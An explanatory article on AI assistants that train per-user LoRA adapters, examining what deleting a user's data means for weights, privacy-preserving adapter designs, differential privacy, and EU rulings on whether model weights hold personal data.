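# AI models that adapt their weights to each user: deletion, consent, audit and safety rollback

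## How a model comes to hold one user's data in its weights

Per-user weight adaptation means training a small part of an AI model on one person's data and loading that part whenever the person uses the model. Most AI assistants remember their users more simply, by keeping written notes and pasting them into the conversation. A person can read, correct or delete a note, but nobody can do that directly with trained weights. This makes it harder for the company that runs the system to obtain consent, answer a deletion request, check that the data is gone, and undo an update that made the system less safe.

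### Weights, fine-tuning and LoRA

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most of that computation is multiplication by matrices, which are large grids of numbers. These numbers are the model's weights. A developer sets them by training the model. A program uses the model to predict the next token of some real text, measures how far off the prediction was, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over a very large amount of text. A fact learned this way is spread over many weights, each of which also helps store many other facts.

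Developers normally freeze the weights at release. Fine-tuning starts the same procedure again on a smaller set of data. A provider could in principle fine-tune the whole model for each user, but a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a million private copies would come to 16 petabytes. An adapter avoids this. It is a small set of extra weights added to a frozen base model, the model that all users share. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which replaces a matrix W0 of the base model with

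W = W0 + BA

Suppose W0, which stays frozen, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, so their product BA is the same size as W0. Given an input of 4,096 numbers, A reduces it to 8 numbers and B expands those to 4,096. The model adds the result, which most implementations first multiply by a fixed constant, to W0's output for the same input. The 8 is the rank, which caps how many independent directions the adapter has for changing the output. Training usually begins with B full of zeros, so the adapter does nothing at first. It then adjusts only A and B, which together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W0.

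A provider can keep A and B in their own file and apply them only when their owner is using the model, or it can add BA to W0 once and save the sum, which is called merging. The choice matters for deletion because removing an unmerged adapter leaves the original base model, while a merged copy is a full-sized model with the user's data mixed into its weights.

In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) tested whether so small a file takes in anything personal, using data from 150 people. Each participant exported a Google search history, and the researchers collected the text of the pages behind it. They then trained one adapter per person on a frozen model of 0.6 billion weights, using DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the size and direction of each weight change separately. They held back part of each person's text and measured how well the model predicted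 it. Loading the person's own adapter improved prediction by an average of 0.380 nats per token, which means the model gave each token of the unseen text roughly 1.46 times the probability it gave without the adapter.

Much of that gain was generic, since an adapter also helped with strangers' text. The advantage specific to its own person was 0.107 nats, or about 11 percent more probability per token. It was small but clearly measurable, and it tended to grow with the amount of text a person had supplied, so individual reading habits do leave a trace in the weights. The adapters did worse at imitating the person. On 36 quiz questions they made the model more knowledgeable in general, but where a participant had answered wrongly, the adapter made the model less likely to give that participant's wrong answer. The experiment did not test whether anyone could extract a specific sentence from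 the weights.

### The running example

Take a provider whose assistant runs on a base model of 8 billion weights, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 (the length of the list of numbers that passes from one layer to the next). The provider gives each user a LoRA adapter of rank 8 on two square matrices in every layer. The arithmetic is short:

- One matrix needs 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers.
- One user needs 65,536 × 2 matrices × 32 layers = 4,194,304 numbers, about 4.2 million.
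- At two bytes per number, that is 8.4 megabytes per user.
- A million users need 8.4 terabytes.

An adapter is about the size of a couple of phone photos. A million of them would fit on one large hard drive, so storage cost is no reason not to give each user their own.

One of the users is Ines. Over several months she asks the assistant for help with emails, a household budget and travel plans, and along the way she mentions that she has epilepsy. The provider trains her adapter on these conversations. Ines also works in a team of 40 colleagues, and the team has an adapter of its own, which the provider trains on the documents and chats of all 40. Finally, the provider trains one further component on conversations from all of its users and loads it for everyone. When Ines uses the assistant at work, each adapted matrix is a sum:

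W = W0 + (BA)everyone + (BA)team + (BA)Ines

| Part | Whose data trained it | Whom it serves | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, W0 | The developer's original training data | Everyone | 16 GB |
| Component for all users | A million users | Everyone | 8.4 MB, if it has the same shape |
| Team adapter | 40 colleagues, Ines among them | Those 40 | 8.4 MB, if it has the same shape |
| Per-user adapter | Ines | Ines | 8.4 MB |

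Only the part in the last row belongs to her alone. If she also mentioned the diagnosis in a work chat, traces of it may be in three of the four parts.

### What "delete" means in each place

A provider can keep what it learns about Ines in text notes, in her per-user adapter, or in shared weights, meaning weights that serve more than one person. It may well use all three at once.

A text note is a record in a database. It might read "has epilepsy, avoid venues with strobe lights", and the system copies it into the prompt when it seems relevant. To delete it, the provider removes the record, and the next conversation runs as if the note had never existed. However, the same detail may also be stored elsewhere. OpenAI warns users in its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory made from it, and that deleting the memory leaves the chat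 in place. Someone who wants a detail gone has to delete it from both, and from any files or connected apps that contain it. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Anthropic describes a similar rule for its assistant Claude in *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. When a conversation expires or the user deletes it, the memories drawn from it remain until the user deletes those too. These copies are a nuisance but manageable, because the provider can search text for a word like "epilepsy".

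The provider can remove all of Ines's data in this place by deleting her adapter, an 8.4-megabyte file, along with every earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at one moment), the backups, any merged version, and the copy that a server may still have in memory. It also has to delete the conversations themselves, or the next round of training will put the same material back. The provider can't open the file and remove only the diagnosis, because no single one of its 4.2 million numbers stores the fact that Ines has epilepsy. If she wants to keep her adapter and lose that one fact, the surest way is to train a new adapter on everything else she wrote, which is a small job with one person's data and so few weights.

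No file in shared weights corresponds to Ines. Deleting the team adapter would remove her contribution, but also those of 39 colleagues who didn't ask for deletion. In the component for all users, her conversations changed the same numbers as a million other people's. The provider can retrain the component without her data, or try to edit the weights to reduce her influence. Retraining does remove her data, and the compute it takes depends on how much has to be retrained, from a modest amount for a team of 40 to a very large amount for a base model. *Why We Need Continual Learning* (Aubakirova and Bornstein, 2026) therefore goes too far in calling unlearning impossible on the ground that training has no operation for subtraction. It is right, though, that nothing as simple as removing a record exists here.

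A note stored as deletable text can also contribute later to the weights of a model that serves everyone. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models while a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Turning off memory does not turn off this setting, and turning off this setting does not turn off memory.

### Why anyone would choose weights

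Notes are much easier to delete, but a model has to read them again each time it uses them. The main reason to store data in weights instead is to avoid that repeated computation, which is small for a page about Ines but large for ten years of a company's documents. Sabri Eyuboglu, a co-founder of the start-up Engram, gives the example of a 70,000-word legal contract. The text takes up about 400 kilobytes, but the working memory a model builds while reading it can exceed 100 gigabytes. That figure appears in the launch announcement from Engram (2026), which sells a remedy for the problem and so had an incentive to pick a striking case.

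Adapting a model's weights to a user may also make its responses better. Aubakirova and Bornstein argue that some knowledge, such as the rhythm of one person's speech, is too tacit to write down, and that a model that has absorbed someone's patterns can handle new situations that a model with a list of past facts can't. They concede that how far this holds is an open empirical question. The results from Wigbels and colleagues give some reason for caution, since their adapters absorbed people's text but didn't answer quiz questions more like those people.

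### Who does this as of late 2026

The companies that make the large assistants describe memory as information that the system retrieves and adds to the model's context. ChatGPT draws on saved memories, past chats, custom instructions, files and connected apps. In June 2026 OpenAI launched a new version of "dreaming", a background process that composes a memory from many conversations. This memory serves as context for later chats and does not retrain the model. Users can review a summary of it, but OpenAI acknowledges that the summary leaves some things out, so even text memory is not fully visible to the user. Anthropic stores Claude's memory as a list of topics that the user can open, edit and delete one by one. By default it leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, so Ines's diagnosis would stay out unless she chose otherwise.

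Google's Gemini works similarly. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how users add, find and delete facts they want the assistant to keep. A newer feature, Personal Intelligence, draws on past chats and connected services, including Google Photos and YouTube history. These sources hold far more than fits into a prompt, so Google selects the relevant details for each request, a method reported by Android Authority as "context packing".

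Engram is the clearest example of a company that trains customers' information into model weights. It launched on 23 June 2026 with $98 million in funding. Co-founder Jessy Lin said on *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast episode from Sequoia Capital, one of Engram's investors, that the company trains a separate model for each team inside a workspace, mostly by fine-tuning adapters such as LoRA. Chief executive Dan Biderman added that Engram needs direct access to the weights, so open models are the easiest to work with. He said the company could train for individuals too, but teams have more material and collect it with more discipline. Engram aims to reach every person's phone "one day". For now, its models are much more like the adapter for Ines's team than Ines's own.

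Some of Engram's technical groundwork comes from Cartridges, a method that Eyuboglu and others developed before the company existed. It trains an attention cache, the store of intermediate numbers a model normally computes while reading. The model then loads the trained cache in place of the documents. These numbers are not strictly weights of the model, but for deletion they behave much like an adapter. A provider can delete the whole file but can't read it or remove a single line.

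Engram states in its announcement that its models match or beat the best general models with up to 100 times fewer tokens. Simon Last, a co-founder of the workspace company Notion, reported more modest results from Notion's tests, with quality approaching that of the leading models for about a tenth of the tokens. Microsoft's Jason Graefe spoke only of what the approach "could" do. According to the company profile in AI Engineer's *Engram*, by late August the first product was an interface for building agents on large shared workspaces, the work with Notion and with the legal AI company Harvey was in development, and the Microsoft 365 project was still a pilot. Harvey already offers its customers an ordinary text memory feature and promises that it never uses individual memories to train AI models. The same firm can thus sell text memory under that promise while it develops trained memory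 with a partner, and a customer would need to know which kind a given feature uses.

The launch of First Person Labs left unclear whether the company trains weights at all. It came out of stealth in November 2026, seven months after its founding. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, introduced it as a bet that models can become more personal than the notes of ChatGPT and Claude Code allow, which could mean a per-user adapter or a better system of notes. The fullest public vision of a model trained for one person is a proposal, Gwern's *Guardian Angels* (2025). It argues for a "digital twin" that emulates a single user's values and preferences, and Gwern expects that prompting a frozen model will not be enough to produce one.

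### Frozen weights as a boundary

Developers first froze models at release for convenience, but much safety practice now depends on the weights staying fixed. A developer tests the trained model for safety and releases the same file, so the findings stay relevant. An outside auditor can examine the identical model months later. If the model gives a harmful answer, investigators can load the exact weights that produced it, and a single repair covers every user.

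In their essay, Aubakirova and Bornstein call the separation of training from deployment "a safety, auditability, and governance boundary". They write for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and, as investors in the field, have an interest in the success of models that keep learning. Their list of risks is therefore more credible than an opponent's would be, though the essay asserts the risks without measuring them. Safety training can weaken unpredictably, even after fine-tuning on harmless data. An attacker can feed the system bad material that has a lasting effect on the weights. Private details end up in the weights, where they are much harder to filter than in text. And because the model keeps changing, an auditor cannot certify it once and for all.

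The experiment by Wigbels and colleagues gives a small example of an unplanned change. They trained their adapters only to predict the text of web pages. On a set of control questions, the adapted models got about 0.71 correct, against 0.50 for the base model, when the researchers scored the content of each answer option. When the researchers instead read off which letter the adapted models chose (A, B, C or D), the models did no better than chance. A provider that tested only for knowledge would have recorded the improvement and missed this failure. The researchers had expected this kind of training to damage the ability to follow instructions, and designed their scoring around it.

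The boundary was always less clear than the argument suggests. Aubakirova and Bornstein themselves point out that a frozen model's apparent abilities change radically with its prompt. The prompt for Ines's assistant includes a page of notes about her, so the assistant already behaves a little differently from the one the developer tested. But an investigator can read those notes and remove them to restore the tested behaviour.

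They also overstate the case when they write that a continuously updating model can't be versioned. Ines's adapter is a file, and the provider can save and label a copy after each update. The difficulty is the number of copies. If the provider updates every adapter nightly, it puts a million new models into service each morning, and last month's safety report covers none of them exactly. Some of the old protection survives if the provider leaves the adapters unmerged, because W0 never changes and unloading an adapter restores exactly the weights the provider tested. Updates to the shared component are riskier because they change the assistant for a million people at once, including those whose adapters the provider trained on top of the previous version.

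## Keeping each user's learning separate from shared weights

Before training anything, the provider chooses which weights Ines's conversations may change, and that choice mostly determines how hard it is to delete what the model learned from her. In the running example, her conversations change both her own adapter and the shared weights, so deleting her adapter leaves the changes to the shared weights in place. It is therefore useful to ask of any design what the model retains from a user after the provider deletes that user's own file.

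### The Separable Expert Architecture

In *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026), Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach of Microsoft AI propose a design that aims to make the answer "nothing". They build the model from three layers and allow user data into only one of them.

The first layer is a frozen base model. The second consists of four "experts", shared LoRA adapters of rank 32 for security, programming, database queries and general instructions. The researchers trained these on curated sets of examples, about 76,000 of them for security, and not on users' conversations. The third layer is a file of 2 to 5 megabytes for each user, with three parts:

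- The routing bias is a list of four numbers, one per expert, that tracks which subjects the user tends to ask about.
- The steering vectors capture style, such as how long or how formal the user likes answers to be. To make one, a program compares the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) on pairs of texts that differ in the trait.
- The personal adapter has rank 4. The researchers trained it on pairs of responses, one that suits the user and one that doesn't, using direct preference optimization, a method that makes the first more probable relative to the second. Everything else stayed frozen during this training.

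Suppose Ines asks this system about her household budget. A small classifier, the router, estimates which subjects the request touches and gives a weight of 0.4 to programming, 0.4 to database queries and 0.2 to general instructions. Her file contains a bias of 0.4 towards the general expert. The system adds half of that bias, which raises the general expert's weight to 0.4 and the total to 1.2, then rescales the weights so that each of the three experts gets a third. It merges the weighted experts and her personal adapter with the base model, adds her steering vectors to the activations at a few layers, and generates the answer.

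The design rests on a rule called the separation invariant, under which everything specific to a user sits in that user's file and the shared parts contain nothing that identifies a user. Deleting the file is therefore necessary and sufficient to remove the user from the inference system, the part that answers requests. Establishing this takes no measurement, because if no user's data ever changed the shared weights, they contain nothing to remove.

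The invariant doesn't cover the conversations themselves, or anything about Ines that the developer of the base model collected from the public web. A personal adapter also works only with the base model it was trained on, so a provider that moves to a new base model has to train every adapter again, which gives it a reason to keep Ines's old conversations.

Deletion takes three steps. First, the system answers a set of general prompts without loading the user's file and compares how often each token appears with a stored baseline from the model without any user's file. The KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, must stay below the larger of 0.15 nats and twice the gap that random sampling alone produces. The provider then overwrites the file with zeros, and finally logs the deletion, the test result and the time.

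Schneider and colleagues describe the comparison as a sanity check and base the guarantee on the invariant. They are right to, because the check can't detect the failure that matters most. Both sides use the same experts, so if somebody had trained an expert on Ines's conversations by mistake, her data would affect both sides equally and the test would pass. A provider that adopts this design needs good records of the data used to train each shared adapter at least as much as it needs the test.

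The researchers also tested whether one user's file affects another user's answers by measuring how much more alike two users' outputs were than the shared model alone would explain. The excess was 0.009 on Phi-3.5-mini, a model of 3.8 billion weights, and 0.049 on Llama-3.1-8B. Both are close to zero, as expected from a system that loads one user's file at a time. But the test was very easy, because the four users were synthetic profiles (a security expert, a casual coder, a data analyst and a general user) that each matched a different expert. Two security experts with different tastes would have been a harder test.

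The personalization was modest too. One measure counted the words typical of the user's style in each answer. On Phi-3.5-mini, the security expert's answers averaged 3.01 such words and the general user's 0.21. Ines, with her emails and travel plans, is much more like the general user. The design also creates a new target for theft because it puts everything learned about a person's behaviour in one small file. Both base models are public, so a thief who copied the file could load it on a private machine and question it as much as they liked. Schneider and colleagues consider encryption and access controls necessary for any deployment.

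### Designs that borrow from other users

Most research on personal adapters has focused on accuracy and storage rather than deletion, and most of it uses other people's data at some stage. Researchers usually evaluate these adapters on LaMP, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can predict what a particular person would write or choose, such as the tag they would give a film.

The standard design is One PEFT Per User, where PEFT (parameter-efficient fine-tuning) means training a small add-on such as a LoRA adapter. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) first train a common adapter on one group of users to teach the model the task, and merge it into the base model. They then train a private adapter for each user in a second group. The groups don't overlap, so deleting a private adapter removes what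 the model learned from its owner. What the model learned from the first group is part of the base model that everybody uses, so those users have no adapter of their own to delete.

*PLUME* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a common adapter on the pooled histories of all users. It then gives each user a small private matrix C between the adapter's two factors, so that BA becomes BCA, plus a few extra weights. The private part is less than 5 percent of the size of a normal adapter. But deleting C doesn't remove the effect of the user's history on A and B.

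Other designs build a user's adapter from other people's adapters. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) trains adapters for 50 users who agree to share them, and cuts each adapter into pieces, one for each place it acts on the model. For a new user, the system runs their history through the model, picks the best-matching pieces at each layer and takes a weighted average. The user's own file lists only which pieces to use and in what proportion. It needs about 38 times less storage than a private adapter, and the method is nearly as accurate. *MTA* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) merges the adapters of the two most similar "anchor" users into the base model and trains a very small private adapter on top.

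In both designs, the provider can easily delete the data of someone who uses shared adapters but contributes none. Deletion is harder when someone who shared an adapter withdraws it. With Personalized Pieces, the provider can remove that person's pieces from the pool and reassemble the affected adapters without any training. With MTA, the provider has to redo the merge without the anchor, and probably has to retrain the private adapters it built on the old merge.

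Merging adapters doesn't reliably hide which ones were combined either. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) merged adapters for different subject areas and tested whether the result still revealed which subjects it contained. The test scored about 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the adapters covered subjects rather than individual people, this is only weak evidence about personal data.

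A hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, avoids training for each user. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train one on many users' histories so that it can turn a new user's profile into an adapter. This takes 0.57 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds for ordinary training. Deleting the adapter alone achieves little, because the provider can regenerate it from the profile.

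The same speed would help Ines if she wanted an adapter that didn't reflect her epilepsy diagnosis. The provider could delete the diagnosis from her profile and history and immediately generate a new adapter. This doesn't help the people whose histories trained the hypernetwork. The method's researchers also warn that an adapter is a compressed profile that somebody might reverse-engineer.

*Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (2026) goes furthest in shrinking the part of the model that is kept private to each user. Sui, Malla and colleagues trained adapters for many users independently, looked for weight changes that the adapters had in common, and found that much of each adapter was shared. Thirty-two shared directions, 0.8 percent of those available, captured between 54 and 68 percent of the "energy" (the summed squares of the weight changes) in the adapters of other users, which had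 not been used to find those directions.

LINEUP, a design that came out in October 2026, learns a bank of 32 shared factors from one group of users. For each request, it picks four factors that fit the user's history and the question, then makes a final correction with a private code of eight numbers, which takes up 16 bytes. For 1,024 users, the whole system needs about 151 megabytes, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for private adapters. The provider also holds each user's history, or at least a numerical summary of it, because LINEUP needs it to pick the factors.

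In *PRISP*, Park, Kim and Moon (2026) point out that the examples researchers use to teach a model the LaMP tasks come from other users, so designs that appear to keep users separate still build on those people's data. Their few-shot method avoids this by using a hypernetwork to generate a starting adapter from a written description of the task, then adjusting the adapter with ten items from the user's own history.

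| Design | Private to the user | Shared, and whose data trained it | What survives deletion of the private part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable Expert Architecture | Routing bias, steering vectors, rank-4 adapter | Base model and four experts; curated examples | Nothing from users in the experts |
| One PEFT Per User | One adapter | Common adapter inside the base model; a separate group of users | The separate group's data |
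| PLUME | Small matrices and a few extra weights | Common adapter; all users | The user's own data, along with everyone else's |
| Personalized Pieces | List of pieces and their proportions | Pool of pieces and an adapted base model; sharers and a further group of users | The sharers' and further group's data |
| MTA | Very small adapter | Bank of adapters; anchor users | The anchor users' data |
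| Profile-to-PEFT (the hypernetwork) | Profile and generated adapter | Hypernetwork; many training users | The training users' data |
| LINEUP | Eight numbers and the user's history | Factors, correction maps and an adapted base model; a separate group of users | The separate group's data |
| PRISP, few-shot version | Adjusted adapter | Base model and a hypernetwork that works from task descriptions | No LaMP user's history |

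Most designs look reassuring in the last column because the experiments use different people as contributors and recipients. A company with a million users has no separate group of contributors, and its own users are the obvious source of training data for the shared part. If Ines is both a contributor and a recipient, deleting her file leaves her data in the shared weights in One PEFT Per User and LINEUP, just as it does in PLUME.

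### Differential privacy when the shared part learns from users

Some providers will still want a shared part that learns from their users, like the component for everyone in the running example. Membership inference can help show what that part reveals. It estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Fine-tuned models are more vulnerable to this than pretrained ones. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes the difference to fine-tuning's smaller data sets and repeated passes over them.

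Small adapters leak less. *JUMP* (2026) tested an attack on language models that generate text by filling in masked words. The attack scored between 0.512 and 0.675 on LoRA adapters, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and the score rose with the size of the adapter. On a fully fine-tuned model, it scored 0.938. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that a higher rank improved the model but also strengthened the attack. A low rank therefore gives some protection but no guarantee.

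Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. Let D be the training data with Ines's conversations and D′ the same data without them. Training involves random choices, so either data set could lead to many different models. Call the training procedure M, and let S be any set of possible results, for example all the models that complete "Ines has" with "epilepsy". The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of data sets that differ by one person, in either order, and for every S,

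Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality means that one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small extra probability δ. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.11, at ε = 1 it is 2.7, and at ε = 3 it is 20. δ should be far below one divided by the number of people, because a program that published the full record of one random person out of a million would satisfy the inequality with δ at one in a million.

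The inequality limits how well anyone can tell whether Ines took part. Suppose a membership test wrongly flags 1 percent of the people whose data the provider never used. At ε = 1, the same test can correctly flag at most about 2.7 percent of the people whose data the provider did use, and at ε = 3, at most about 20 percent. The inequality does not limit what the model learns about Ines from other people. If five colleagues mention her epilepsy in their own chats, those chats are in D′ as well.

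The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each training step, the program calculates separately how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed limit, adds the changes together, and adds random noise in proportion to the limit. The provider has to apply the limit to each person's total contribution, because a limit on each message guarantees privacy only for a single message, and a user may have written thousands.

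Differential privacy adds noise to hide each person's contribution, and the amount needed is the same whether the group has 40 members or a million. Relative to the average contribution, the noise is negligible for a million people but 25,000 times larger for a team of 40. Differential privacy can therefore work for the component that serves everyone, but a team adapter would probably learn very little because of the noise.

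Repeated updates weaken the privacy guarantee. If the provider updates the component every night at ε = 0.1, each time with data that includes Ines's, the simplest rule adds the values together, giving 3 after a month and 36.5 after a year. A tighter bound grows more slowly, at first roughly with the square root of the number of updates, but it still reaches about 14 after a year (with an extra δ of one in a million). At 14, including her data could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about a million, so the guarantee is too weak to protect anyone. A provider has to set a total budget in advance and then update less often, add more noise, or stop using a person's data when the budget runs out.

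Schneider and colleagues call DP-SGD the natural next step for updating their experts from user data, but they haven't tried it. Besides the privacy budget, they expect it to require more computation and reduce quality at low ε. They also hope that pooling updates from many users would strengthen the guarantee, but they haven't verified that their system meets the mathematical conditions for this.

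Differential privacy is not erasure, however small ε is. The provider trained on Ines's data, and the model does not change when she asks for deletion. She has only an assurance, fixed before she asked, that her effect on the model was limited. The assurance also weakens as requests add up. For a group of k people, the factor grows from e^ε to e^(kε), so at ε = 1 it is 2.7 for Ines alone but about 22,000 for ten people who all request deletion. Differential privacy is still worth having for a provider that can't keep a shared part free of user data, because it limits the damage if removal later turns out to be slow or incomplete.

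### What separation costs

The personal adapter in the Separable Expert Architecture has a low rank, which makes sense mainly because most people supply too little data to train a larger adapter well. Schneider and colleagues instead describe less expressive personalization as a tradeoff for deletability. That seems too pessimistic, because deleting a file is equally complete at rank 8 and rank 64, and a larger file costs little to store.

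Giving up learning across users is the more serious loss, especially for new users. In MTA, Li and colleagues tested film tagging for people with ten items of history each. A private adapter alone got 29 percent of the tags right, merged adapters from similar users got 36 percent, and the two together got 44 percent. The reported accuracies all fit a test of only 72 questions. If the test was that small, the gap between 29 and 44 percent is 11 answers, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

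The gap is much smaller for people with long histories. When Sui and colleagues compared the two methods on very active users, private adapters tagged 62 percent of films correctly and LINEUP 65 percent. But both started from a base model already trained on the task with other users' data. That training had raised the base model's accuracy from 3 to 47 percent before any personalization. Much of that gain probably has little to do with taste, since the model first had to learn to answer with one of fifteen permitted tags. It could learn that just as well from volunteers' data or invented examples.

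Results from Park and colleagues support this by showing that a provider can personalize a model without other users' data. Their method, which used a task description instead of that data, averaged 0.378 across the LaMP tasks, against 0.355 for One PEFT Per User. But it scored worse on two of the three writing tasks, and One PEFT Per User had only 50 examples from which to learn each task, so the comparison doesn't show that other users' data is useless.

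Ines's provider could therefore train the shared component on volunteers' data and use her conversations only for her own adapter. The team adapter is harder to handle because it is meant to learn from 40 colleagues, who are too few for differential privacy, and no public data set can stand in for their projects. The provider can keep the team's documents as text and look them up for each request, which takes more computation. Or it can train the adapter and accept that a deletion request from any of the 40 may require retraining it.

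## When adapted weights count as personal data

Ines's colleagues can make the provider retrain the team adapter only if they have a legal right over what it contains. In the European Union, that right comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to have their personal data deleted. The duty to delete it falls on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data. Here the controller is the provider, though for the team adapter it may also be Ines's employer. Her saved conversations are plainly personal data, but regulators disagree about whether weights contain any. If they don't, Article 17 doesn't apply to them.

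### The legal test

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". Weights could fall outside this definition if they don't relate to anyone, or if nobody can identify the person they relate to. Under Recital 26 of the regulation's preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or another person, judged by objective factors such as cost, time and the available technology.

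The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this test in *Breyer* in 2016. German federal government websites logged their visitors' dynamic IP addresses, which an internet provider assigns anew for each connection. The government couldn't identify a visitor from the address alone, but the internet provider could. The Court held that the addresses were personal data in the government's hands if it had a legal way to obtain the provider's identifying information. Data can therefore be personal even when another company holds the information needed to identify someone. However, as the Court restates in a digest of its case law, a means of identification doesn't count if the risk of identification is insignificant in reality, because the law prohibits using that means or because using it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

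*EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency for failing banks, had collected from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. The SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a random code in place of each author's name, and only the SRB could match codes to people (Chiara, 2025, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, argued that the comments were personal data for everyone as long as the matching information existed.

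The Court disagreed. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), replacing names with codes may prevent everyone except the controller from identifying the author. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, but not necessarily for Deloitte. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data essentially as the GDPR does. A pending reform would add a version of this relative approach to the GDPR.

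Two other points in the ruling matter for adapters. Information relates to a person if any one of its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Data that is impersonal in one company's hands can also become personal when the company gives it to someone who can identify the person. It is then personal data for the recipient and, indirectly, for the company.

### Two regulators' views of what a model contains

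In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that a language model stores no personal data. According to the paper, training leaves only numbers that express how tokens, such as syllables, tend to go together. A token carries no information about anyone and, unlike an IP address, doesn't refer to a particular person. The authority also argued that a true statement about someone in a model's output doesn't prove that the model stored it, because the model composes new text each time and may be right by chance. Some attacks do extract training data, but in the authority's view they take too much effort to count as means "reasonably likely to be used". On this view, Ines could demand that her data be deleted from the system's inputs and outputs, but not from the model. Training on personal data would still need a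 legal basis.

That September the Irish authority asked for a common European position, since the national authorities didn't have one. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, responded in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion starts from the premise that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. The Board says personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. The parameters look nothing like the original text, but someone may still be able to extract the information. Research has shown that this sometimes works and occasionally happens by accident.

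The Board therefore requires each model to be assessed individually. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant chance that someone will extract that person's data directly from the weights or obtain it by querying the model, whether on purpose or not. Output filters help only with queries, and the assessment also has to consider people with direct access to the weights. The controller has to document why it believes the model is anonymous. If the documents don't convince the authority, the authority can find that the controller has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

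Anonymity depends on what someone can get back out of the data, so the first Hamburg premise doesn't show that a model is anonymous. A single letter carries no information about anyone either, but a medical file isn't anonymous just because it consists of letters or has been compressed. The premise about effort is much better, and the Board accepts the principle behind it, since its own test for anonymity also requires only that the risk be insignificant. But that premise is an empirical claim that may be true of only some models, so it can't support a thesis about all language models.

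National authorities should take the "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, but it doesn't bind the courts. It also sets no number below which a likelihood becomes insignificant.

### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

Courts have come closest to this question in copyright cases. In November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports the central finding that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the disputed lyrics in a form users could retrieve. The court considered it irrelevant that the models hold probability values rather than a plain copy. In passages translated by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the judges called the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the models and declined to settle how memorisation works in detail. The evidence included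 the very high probabilities the models gave to the tokens of the memorised text, "often close to 100%", as quoted in Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

*Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court treated memorising text in the model and outputting it in an answer as two separate acts of reproduction. Under the ruling, OpenAI had therefore infringed copyright before any user asked for a song.

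Data protection can borrow the court's reasoning about the form in which a model stores text. The court rejected the argument that a model holds only statistics, because people could extract the text from it. That undermines the first Hamburg premise.

The legal test for copyright doesn't carry over to personal data. Copyright infringement depends on whether someone has reproduced a protected work, whereas the GDPR covers information that relates to an identifiable person. A model that answers "Ines takes medication for seizures" may not have copied any of her sentences, but it has disclosed personal data. Even a wrong guess about her would count, because the EDPB counts inaccurate inferences as personal data. Proof that a model memorised a famous song is also weak evidence that it memorised Ines's remark, because the lyrics appear on many websites and so recur in training, while she may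 have mentioned her diagnosis only twice.

The judgment is under appeal at the Higher Regional Court of Munich. The Munich judges did not refer the underlying questions of EU law to the Court of Justice, although both sides had suggested it.

Later decisions haven't settled the matter. On 31 July 2026 the same Munich chamber, with the same presiding judge, ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung* (2026) reports the judge's reasoning that if songs go into the training and come out recognisably, copyright can't have vanished in between. That judgment isn't final either, and *KI-Urteil* (2026), a music magazine's report from the same day, notes that the OpenAI case was still under appeal. A British court reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, finding that an image model had learned from Getty Images'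 photos without storing them.

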